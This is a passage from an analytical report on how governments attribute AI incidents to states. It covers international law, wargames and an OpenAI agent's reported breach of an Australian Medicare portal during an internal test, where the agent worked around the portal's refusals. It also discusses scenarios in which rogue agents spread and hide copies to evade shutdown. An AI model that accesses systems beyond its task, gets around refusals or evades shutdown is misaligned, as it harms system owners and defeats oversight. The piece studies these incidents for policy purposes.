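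U.S. statements about the origin became more contradictory in June 2026. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which states a laboratory origin as fact. That same month, ODNI (2026) sent U.S. Right to Know its final response in the lawsuit that led to the release of the January 2025 memo, which describes the agencies as divided. A Chinese official could quote the June documents as evidence that Washington was hostile, or the memo as evidence that it did not know the origin.

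### From missing records to blame

A refusal to hand over records looks like an admission, but how much it reveals depends on how often that government refuses anyway. Suppose that a secretive government withholds its records 95% of the time after a laboratory accident and 80% of the time after a natural outbreak. An open government does so 50% of the time after an accident and 5% of the time otherwise. The percentages are invented. Two observers start with different estimates of the chance of a leak and then learn that the government is withholding its records:

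| Observer's estimate beforehand | If the government is usually secretive | If the government is usually open |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 71% |
| 80% | 83% | 98% |

A government's silence about an outbreak is nearly conclusive evidence of a leak if that government is usually open, but does little to resolve the disagreement if it is usually secretive. The American committee of 1980 used this reasoning when it argued that Moscow's silence about Sverdlovsk was suspicious because Moscow usually announced natural epidemics. China's secrecy during SARS and the first weeks in Wuhan makes a similar inference about China much weaker.

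When several explanations are still possible, a government can choose the one that suits it without saying anything demonstrably false. American leaders can blame Beijing for the deaths by pointing to a laboratory leak, while Chinese leaders can deny responsibility altogether by saying the virus was imported. Officials who have publicly committed to one explanation then have a reason to distrust any inquiry that might contradict it.

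The suspected government has its own reasons to refuse an inquiry. Singling out one country implies that it has done something wrong, and its records may contain other embarrassments even if they clear it of the main charge. The accuser may also distrust an inquiry that the suspect has arranged. In April 1980, American diplomats speculated that Moscow might ask WHO to investigate Sverdlovsk on terms that kept foreign specialists out of the city.

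Reciprocal visits are one way around this. The 1988 newsletter that carried Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* called on both superpowers to open their defensive laboratories to each other's scientists. Because both sides must accept such visits, they do not imply an accusation, but they are slow to arrange and easy to stop, as the visits of the 1990s showed.

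### Did rivalry cause the blame?

A sceptic could reply that this gives too much weight to the missing data, and that states blame each other because they are already rivals, with an unexplained outbreak only giving them an opportunity.

Existing political tensions seem to have influenced how governments responded to suspected leaks. The origin of the 1977 influenza virus was highly uncertain, and no government made an issue of it. The United States made its charge over Sverdlovsk three months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. China's quarrel with Australia was also older than the pandemic. China had opened its investigation into Australian barley in November 2018, and the deadline happened to fall in the week it imposed the tariffs. In November 2020, the Chinese embassy gave journalists a list of 14 grievances that included both Australia's call for an inquiry and its exclusion of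 Huawei from its 5G network.

But rivalry explains the timing poorly. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in 1977 too. In January 2020 Washington and Beijing had been in a trade war for well over a year, and Trump was still thanking China. He changed his account when many Americans were dying and voters might hold him responsible. Evidence also mattered, at least to analysts. The CIA did not endorse the rumours about Sverdlovsk until it had better reports, and American agencies still disagree about COVID-19 even though the president has declared the question closed.

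Rivalry probably better explains who accuses whom, while missing evidence probably better explains why the dispute can last for years. The two are hard to separate, because a government that expects its rivals to use its records against it has more reason to keep them secret. The evidence about Sverdlovsk came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when a president who felt deceived by the military and the KGB wanted the truth known. Relations and evidence improved at the same time, so the case can't show which of them ended the dispute.

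### Would logs settle an AI case?

A virus carries traces of its ancestry but no record of who first caught it or where. After more than six years, nobody has established how the outbreak in Wuhan began. An AI agent's logs, if complete, record how an incident began, so an investigator who had them could establish its origin in days.

But if the developer's government is under suspicion, foreigners will wonder whether anyone has edited the logs. The logs may also be too long for people to read, as the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in found. Even a thorough review of that kind might not reassure Chinese officials, who would have to trust two American organisations whose access depended on an American company.

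Somebody may preserve physical evidence without permission, which is an advantage it has over a developer's logs. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, published 37 years after the outbreak, recovered the strain's genome from the victims' tissue and found no sign of genetic engineering.

Investigators could check the developer's logs against those of the hacked organisation, much as Meselson's team compared the victims' locations with the wind. Developers could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file would change the code. A company could therefore prove that it had not altered the logs since depositing the fingerprint, without revealing their contents in advance. The fingerprint would not prove that the logs were complete when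 the company deposited it, and a state could hide an agent by running it on machines whose logs it never fingerprinted.

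## Accident or attack: tracing an AI incident to a state

Complete logs can show how an AI incident began, but the government of an affected state has to settle more than that before it knows whom to blame. Attribution involves four questions:

1. Which system acted?
2. Who was running it?
3. Did anyone intend what it did?
4. Does a state have to answer for it?

Officials often answer one of these questions and talk as if they had answered all four. After the sabotage of French supermarkets, Bessent identified only the system, a Chinese model, while France's accusation against Iran's Revolutionary Guard concerned who ran it and why. If both were right, Iran would be responsible for the spoiled food, and the fact that a Chinese company had built the model would not by itself make China responsible.

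Investigators have to look in different places to learn whether an intruder was an AI agent, who operated it, and what the operator intended. A victim can sometimes tell from its own logs that the intruder was an AI agent, as Hugging Face did. To find the operator, investigators follow rented servers, stolen accounts and payments, which a careful attacker will disguise. The best evidence of intent is the instructions people gave the agent, which the operator has.

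An incident can also be partly an attack and partly an accident. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. If they were right, the Russian military meant to attack Ukraine but may have had no control over the program by the time it reached Denmark. A state that released an AI agent against one enemy could harm neutral countries in the same way.

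### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

Lawyers usually start with the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state if, for example:

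- one of its own organs, such as a ministry or an army, carried it out (Article 4);
- a person or company that exercises governmental authority under the state's law did so in that capacity (Article 5);
- private people acted on its instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8);
- the state later acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own (Article 11).

A private developer testing its own model fits none of these. A government contract would probably not change that unless officials directed the test itself. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States effectively controlled the operations in which they took place.

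A military laboratory would be treated differently because it is an organ of the state, and under Article 7 a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The drafters had people in mind, and how the rule applies to software is unsettled. But officers would have launched the agent, so their government could hardly escape responsibility by blaming the software. The same escape could therefore be an act of the state if it happened at a defence ministry and a private accident if it happened at a company. If both used the same commercial model, a foreign victim might be unable to tell which it was.

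Article 11 gives the originating government a reason to choose its words carefully. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, and the court treated the occupation from that point on as Iran's own act. A government that praised an AI agent's intrusion and decided to keep it going would risk having the intrusion treated as its own act too.

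### The duty to prevent harm

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop a company. The International Law Commission (2001) notes in its commentary that wrongful acts include omissions. The articles leave other rules to define what a state must do. The most relevant here is the duty of *due diligence*, which requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. Two old disputes are the usual authorities for this duty.

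The Trail Smelter case began with a privately owned smelter in British Columbia whose fumes damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". It also set limits on the smelter's operations. The ruling is a helpful precedent for claims against a state that hosts a private AI developer, because Canada had to answer for a company it did not run. But Canada had agreed beforehand to pay for whatever damage the tribunal found, and nobody doubted that the fumes came from the smelter.

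The Corfu Channel case is closer to an AI incident because the culprit was unknown. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without the Albanian authorities knowing, and Albania had not warned approaching ships. Since Albania controlled the territory and most of the evidence, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

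The court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. After the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to collect the mines as evidence. A government that broke into a foreign developer's servers to read its logs could expect the same objection.

Under both precedents, the victim of an AI agent would have a difficult case. Albania watched its coast closely, but no government watches every test at an AI company, so the victim would struggle to show that officials knew about the danger. Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it does, while the United States, Britain and Israel have doubted it. The American position matters most because so many AI developers are American.

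Ignorance is becoming a weaker defence, though, because after the break-ins of 2026 Washington can't easily call the next case unforeseeable. *Force majeure* is becoming a weaker defence for the same reason. Under Article 23, it excuses a state only when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. A state can't use this excuse if it helped cause the situation or had assumed the risk.

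If a state is responsible, it must make full reparation, which can include compensation, an expression of regret or a formal apology. Article 39 requires the injured side's own negligence to be taken into account, so a state might recover less if one of its ministries had left a password exposed.

The injured state may also take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the responsible state, such as a trade commitment. It may not threaten or use force. It must first ask the responsible state to comply and, except in urgent cases, give notice and offer to negotiate. These rules permit countermeasures only against a state that is responsible, so a government that targets a state by mistake commits a wrongful act itself.

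### A satellite in Canada

Cosmos 954, the Soviet satellite that fell on Canada in 1978, is a simpler case because a liability treaty already existed. It carried a small nuclear reactor and scattered radioactive debris over the Northwest Territories on 24 January. Nobody suspected an attack. Canada complained that Moscow had given no warning and had been slow to answer its questions. But Canada did not have to prove that anyone had been careless, because the 1972 convention on liability for damage caused by space objects makes the launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground.

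Canada and the United States searched for the debris for months. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars, more than twice what it claimed and nearly five times what Moscow paid. Even with a treaty there was room for argument, because the convention defines damage as death, injury or harm to property, and most of Canada's claim was for finding and removing debris from nearly empty land.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and supervise. If a similar treaty covered frontier AI, a victim that identified the developer could claim compensation from the developer's government without proving intent, control or negligence. Identifying the developer might be impossible if the agent's operator stayed silent, whereas a satellite that several countries had tracked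 on radar was easy to trace.

The originating states would have much less reason to accept such a treaty than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1972, when each ran its own space programme and could expect to suffer damage as well as cause it. A government that hosts several frontier developers would be promising to pay for the mistakes of companies it barely supervises.

### The convenient excuse

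An attacker could falsely claim that its agent escaped, and none of these rules helps the affected government decide how much to believe such a claim.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 accidents and 100 attacks, and that the originating state promptly discloses its role after 60 of the accidents and 20 of the attacks. A government that receives a disclosure should lower its estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 25%, because 20 of the 80 disclosures follow attacks. If the state stays silent, the government should raise its estimate to 67%, because 80 of the 120 cases of silence are attacks.

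Attackers can learn from this too. If disclosure makes people less suspicious, they have a reason to disclose more often, and the signal then weakens:

| Share of attackers who disclose | Chance of attack after disclosure | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 67% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 57% | 33% |

If 60% of attackers disclose, they do so as often as states that have had accidents, and the victim learns nothing from disclosure. Attackers would have little reason to disclose more often than that, because disclosing would then make a state look more guilty than staying silent.

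An attacker that falsely confesses to an accident gives up the chance that nobody will ever trace the agent. It will therefore keep quiet if it expects to stay hidden and have the accident story ready if it expects exposure. Better tracing could make this excuse more common. For the same reason, an admission is more convincing if it comes before the victim has noticed anything.

The affected government's initial suspicion also matters. If it starts out 90% sure that a rival attacked it, prompt disclosure lowers that only to 75%, using the original rates of 60% and 20%. If it starts out 5% sure that an ally did, even silence raises that only to about 10%. A rival can therefore have a real accident, report it at once and still seem more likely than not to have attacked.

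Silence in the first days is weaker evidence of an attack than these figures suggest, because the originating state may not yet know about the incident. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it had ended. If states disclose 10% of accidents and 3% of attacks that early, silence raises the probability of an attack from 50% to only 52%.

A state could make its account more credible by taking a step that an attacker would find hard to copy, such as handing over complete logs or letting foreign investigators question the staff. Suppose that an accident and an attack seem equally likely at first and that states hand over complete logs after 30% of accidents and 5% of attacks. Handing over the logs would then largely clear a state, lowering the chance of an attack from 50% to 14%. Refusing would raise it only to 58%, because most honest states also refuse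 in order to protect their secrets. A refusal therefore proves little, as in the dispute over COVID-19's origin.

### Rehearsing a rogue AI

Governments have never faced a deadly cyberattack that might have been an accident, but some officials have rehearsed one. RAND, an American research organisation, runs "Day After" exercises about crises involving artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. Girven, who works on the series, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now mentions hundreds.

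*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant scenario, "Robot Insurgency". RAND ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with a total of 50 players. Seventeen were current or former American officials, 11 of whom took part in the last run, and the rest were analysts. The players acted as the heads of government departments who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator acted as national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns.

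In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted the rest of the country. Nobody knows who is behind it, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading and taking over factories.

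The players' advice depended on who or what they blamed for the attack. If China was behind it, they considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Because they feared further attacks, they also favoured more aggressive action before they knew the cause.

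Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that the agents might have compromised. Players also asked for a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In every run, they thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing that both sides had used beforehand. Players in one run noted that the agents might have compromised ordinary telecommunications. If so, a back channel would need to run on separate equipment.

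These results support the idea that how a government interprets the incident determines its response. They are weaker evidence about how it would reach that interpretation, because the organisers gave players the answer in the second turn. Nobody played China, so no player had to decide whether to believe a Chinese claim that an agent had escaped. The players also knew that the exercise was about advanced AI, and many worked on the subject. Smith and colleagues summarise discussions from notes and do not report how many players favoured each option. They used the exercises to find out what the government should prepare, and four short games are not enough to predict what a real cabinet would do while people were dying.

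Other exercises cover more ground but have similar weaknesses. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, played over four years, and concluded that races to build AI are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Their evidence is the experience of the people who ran the games, and a game's rules can make racing more or less dangerous. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a pandemic. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents preliminary findings from a full-day exercise that the think tank held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office.

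In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through a loss-of-control scenario without players. Like the RAND players, they wanted quick ways to communicate with other countries, along with emergency drills and hotlines staffed by experts. This agreement is only modest evidence that such measures are needed, because people who study AI risk wrote both scenarios and may have built in that need.

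*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account of a game in Washington, describes a simulated incident whose cause nobody could doubt. The AI went rogue so openly that the players, who included former officials, agreed to shut down AI internationally. They still lost, because the shutdown took months even with attribution settled, and a copy of the AI had meanwhile hidden on a few computers. This is one person's anecdote, and the game's organisers chose how capable the AI was.

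### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 came closer to the use of force than any known escape of an AI agent. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report during the war with Iran falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

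According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and secret signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and circulated it, and commanders treated it like any other report.

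Four sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that they stopped before anything happened on the water, and the ship continued its voyage. The sources are anonymous, the Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted.

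The chatbot answered a question and people decided what to do with the answer, so this was not a loss-of-control incident. It would also have been an easy case in law, because American forces would have boarded the ship on orders. Under Article 4, that would have made the boarding an act of the United States, whatever the chatbot had said. Beijing would still have had to decide whether to believe the American explanation that a chatbot had made a mistake. That explanation would have been true, but it would have sounded very convenient after an armed boarding.

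Chinese analysts drew a fairly cooperative lesson. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the Global Times that the two countries needed mechanisms to keep technical failures from turning into security crises, and that these would not require them to share algorithms or military models. The Global Times is a state newspaper, so Beijing was at least willing to publish this view.

The same kind of mistake could affect the search for who is behind an AI incident. Investigators will probably use AI to sort through an agent's logs, as the outside reviewers did at OpenAI. If the AI points to the wrong country and somebody pastes the result into a standard report, officials may not notice that the evidence is weak. A frightened government may not think it has time to state which findings came from an AI system and have a person check them against the original logs.

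## An American company's agent in another state's systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The government never had to trace the break-in, because OpenAI eventually sent an email admitting it. Australia's reaction is therefore good evidence of how a government behaves when a company from an allied country admits to an accident that did little harm.

### From the break-in to the announcement

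OpenAI had given an unreleased model a research task in an internal test. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model had to look up public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a reconstruction in the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the model lacked the safeguards public models usually have. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the model found a way around the refusals. This happened between four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California,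 the date most accounts give.

OpenAI said in its email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model saw patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data or kept a way back in. Dinheiro Vivo contradicts the email by listing credentials among the things the model consulted. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, said the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, with no individual claims, payments or medical histories, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

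About three months passed before the public heard of the break-in:

| Period | Approximate length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | Eight weeks | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | Four weeks | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | Nine days | OpenAI and a growing number of Australian officials |
| 19 to 24 September | Five days | Also the prime minister's office |

OpenAI found the break-in during a review of old runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the further delay to "validating and investigating the facts". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news report, reports that Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early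 September, about a week before the government received any formal notice. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the case when they met.

The Australian government was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for public reports of security flaws. Staff saw it the following afternoon, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the agency informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre that day. Newsit's *AI εκτός ελέγχου* (2026) adds that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, heard on 17 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the case nine days after the email.

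OpenAI had offered a briefing in that email. Newsit reports that Services Australia first contacted the company for details on a Tuesday, evidently 22 September. Gallagher said the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing that Tuesday, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, when it was already 24 September in Australia.

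### Whom Canberra blamed

Albanese phoned Altman, who was also in New York for the United Nations meetings, to express Australia's "extreme concern". He publicly complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him announcing a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. He also set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI incidents and consider whether to refer this one to the police.

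Marles spoke more about the technology. He called the breach a warning about AI "being developed without safeguards and without guardrails". He compared the agent to someone climbing a fence that was not particularly high, and stressed that nobody had asked it to climb.

| What Canberra said or did | The reading it fits best |
|---|---|
| Albanese complained to Altman about the late notice | Developer failure |
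| Marles warned about technology built without guardrails | Shared danger, though it also criticises developers |
| The government investigated why its own systems had missed the intrusion | Shared danger |
| Ministers considered whether OpenAI had committed a crime | Developer failure |
| Albanese called for international rules on AI | Shared danger |

The Australian government mostly blamed the company for the silence and the technology for the break-in. None of these statements fits the state-failure reading. There is no public sign that it asked the US government for an explanation, an inquiry or a change in American law, although allies can raise such things privately.

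The idea that the intrusion was a hostile act came up only as a comparison. *Hostile acts without intent*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, argued that a frontier model had hacked a sovereign state "of its own volition". Governments don't normally combine the two ideas in that title, since officials usually call an act hostile because somebody meant it. Marles had already rejected that explanation by saying the intrusion was unintended, relying largely on OpenAI's account of what its model had been told to do.

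The government's complaint about the notification was fair but incomplete. OpenAI had known about the breach for four weeks, and an email to a public inbox was a poor way to tell a foreign government that an AI agent had entered its systems. But the inbox existed to receive reports of security flaws, and the agency left the offer of a briefing unanswered for well over a week. More details came out on 23 November, when Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age reported on 1 December that government staff had worried OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. They evidently saw that whoever spoke first could influence what the public thought had gone wrong.

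The early reassurances may also have understated what the agent did. Marles said on 24 September that its dealings with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", Information Age reported. According to the later timeline, the agent tried to get non-public data from one of them, the Institute of Health and Welfare. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites.

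### The hearing in Sydney

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI. Altman had declined to attend. Kwon began by apologising, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned that it should inform people even when it has only partial information.

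Asked why OpenAI had not gone to ministers, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for "technical counterparties". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as adding that this was not good enough. His explanation is plausible, because a security engineer who finds a flaw in a website normally reports it to the organisation's security team and may not consider that the website belongs to a foreign state.

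Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. The company was spending over US$500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. Anthropic told the committee that it had looked for similar cases in Australian government systems and found none. Both companies said they would welcome a duty to report incidents.

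Kwon also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, because other people might deliberately use agents to attack them. The advice was sensible, but it passed some of the responsibility to the victims.

OpenAI told the committee about a further hack, in New South Wales. The company had begun monitoring models in real time during training tests, which Kwon said allowed it to notify the state government within 48 hours. That was much faster than the 12 weeks it had taken before, but the hack showed that OpenAI's agents were still getting into Australian systems after the company had promised to tighten its safeguards.

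### From a phone call to a bill

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from the taskforce's rapid review. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying the Guardian, lists further duties under consideration, such as publishing safety frameworks and keeping safety controls in place throughout a model's development. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The government expects to publish details of its AI standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce legislation in 2027.

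OpenAI itself will probably escape punishment. In September Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences", but by November the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because it had received no formal report of a crime. The government had apparently not reported the break-in.

A prosecution would have been difficult anyway. Australian offences of unauthorised access generally require that a person meant to gain access and knew they had no permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI did. The review therefore suggested a new offence of *failure to prevent*, which a company could commit if it had not taken reasonable steps to stop its model from doing something harmful. Prosecutors would not have to show that an employee wanted the break-in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer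 was loaded".

These plans are better evidence of what the government believed than the phone call was. They fit the developer-failure reading, but they apply to every developer, not only OpenAI, so ministers evidently expected the problem to recur elsewhere. The government also wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, and its security agencies want them to train models there so that Canberra gains "access and influence" over them. Strict rules could discourage both.

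Albanese had committed to national AI standards in July, before he knew about the Medicare breach. The public was also already uneasy. In an August JWS Research survey, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The breach gave the government a vivid example to support a law it already wanted, and probably made the law stricter. The proposed offence in particular addresses a question that the case had raised.

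### The alliance, the small harm or the private company?

Washington may have escaped blame because the United States is Australia's main ally, because the agent did little damage, or because a private company was running it. All three were true, so this case alone can't show which mattered most.

*The small harm* explains why the demand for punishment faded, but it does not explain the initial reaction well. MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, lost personal and health information on about 12.9 million people in a cyberattack disclosed in 2024. The Medicare portal breach exposed no patient records, as far as anyone knows, yet the prime minister announced it himself and the government now plans a new regulator. People were alarmed that a machine had breached the portal unasked, and the agent had entered a government site connected with a health scheme that Australians trust. Marles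 could therefore consistently call the impact "relatively minor" and the conduct unacceptable.

Canberra could complain directly to a private company, OpenAI, which identified itself, apologised and could change its own tests. A complaint to the State Department would not have fixed anything quickly. The US government was also a victim. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that agents had got into Commerce Department sites and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Albanese treated this as further proof that the world needed rules, and said it was up to OpenAI to explain the breaches. But a state can also be at fault for leaving a company unsupervised. Australia could reasonably have asked why American law had not required OpenAI to warn anyone in August, but it seems not to have asked this publicly.

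*The alliance* may explain that omission. Australia relies on the United States for its defence, including the nuclear-powered submarines it plans to buy under the AUKUS agreement, and had little reason to start a dispute over some health statistics. The alliance had not stopped Australia from regulating American technology companies, and Washington had already criticised its ban on social media for children under 16 and its rules on algorithmic feeds. Australia seems willing to regulate American companies against Washington's wishes while avoiding directly accusing the American government.

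India's response suggests that a government may blame the developer even without an alliance with the United States. India has no defence treaty with the United States, and its cybersecurity agency also directed its requests to developers when it disclosed that AI agents had entered Indian systems. The comparison is imperfect because the agency did not name the companies, and India has other reasons to stay on good terms with foreign investors. Even so, a small harm and an identifiable company may be enough. An alliance would probably matter more after an incident that killed people, when voters would want more than a company's apology.

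### Rules for companies and words at the United Nations

In the week of the announcement, more than 20 countries, including Australia, signed a joint statement calling for global AI standards and continued human control. They warned that efforts to contain AI were falling behind the technology. On the day Albanese spoke, heads of leading AI companies told the UN Security Council about the risks of their own products and asked governments to work together. President Trump attacked calls for a brake on AI in his speech to the General Assembly.

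The joint statement is clear evidence that its signatories were willing to describe AI as a shared danger, but weaker evidence that they would accept sacrifices. Australia has no frontier developer, so global standards would mainly restrict companies based elsewhere. The statement also let Albanese oppose American policy without blaming Washington for the Medicare breach.

Existing European arrangements also concentrate on companies. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, mainly by voluntary agreement with their developers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and fine them. Neither arrangement needs the agreement of the developer's home government, so both are quicker to use than a treaty. They also give officials another reason to treat an incident as a company's failure, since that is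 the failure officials have the power to correct. But a regulator can do little about a foreign laboratory that has no customers in its market and isn't seeking any.

Albanese seems to hope that other countries will copy Australia's rules. In a 2026 speech about AI, published in PM Transcripts, he said that more than 20 nations had introduced or were introducing age limits for social media since Australia's ban. If AI standards spread in the same way, developers could face similar duties in many countries without the United States agreeing to them. Rules for AI tests would be harder to spread, because social media companies serve children in each country, whereas OpenAI can run its tests entirely in the United States.

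### If the agent had been Chinese

If a Chinese company had sent the same email about the same portal and files, the Australian government would have had to decide whether to believe that the agent had acted on its own.

The government's initial suspicion would matter a great deal. At the invented disclosure rates used earlier, a prompt confession lowers a 50% suspicion of an attack to 25%, which is still high for a government deciding whether to trust a Chinese company's software. If officials had started at 5% for an American company, the same email would lower their suspicion to under 2%.

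Details that caused no public alarm in OpenAI's case would also look different if the agent were Chinese. An agent that lists a server's files and leaves a small test file there could be checking whether it can do more later. A spy would have little use for aggregate Medicare statistics, but could want to know how well the government protects its websites. OpenAI's explanation that the model was looking for an answer to its question would be much harder to accept from a Chinese company, even if it were just as true.

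Australia's past conduct somewhat supports this guess. Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* notes that in early 2025 the government banned the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from its staff's devices. It had banned TikTok from them in 2023. It imposed both bans without a known break-in. After the OpenAI breach, by contrast, one of the review's central recommendations was to engage with frontier companies. HeadTopics quotes Marles saying that Australia could not run away from the technology. A Chinese company would probably have faced restrictions on its products, and it is hard to imagine Australia's security agencies asking it to train models in the country.

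Canberra might not have accused Beijing publicly. In 2019 Reuters reported that Australian intelligence had concluded that China was behind a hack of parliament and the main political parties, and that officials had advised keeping this secret to protect trade. By 2024 Australia was more outspoken, and led allied agencies in accusing a hacking group of working for China's Ministry of State Security. Both cases involved suspected espionage, so they don't show how Canberra would react if a Chinese company admitted to an accident.

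The difference might therefore appear more in what ministers asked for than in what they said. They wanted a faster warning and an apology from OpenAI, and they accepted a technical briefing from the company itself. They would probably have wanted complete logs from a Chinese company and an outside check on them. Beijing might have refused both, since the logs could reveal a good deal about the model. Canberra would have learned little from a refusal about what the agent was meant to do, but ministers would have struggled to explain to voters why they believed the company anyway.

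## Washington and Beijing: danger, power and rivalry

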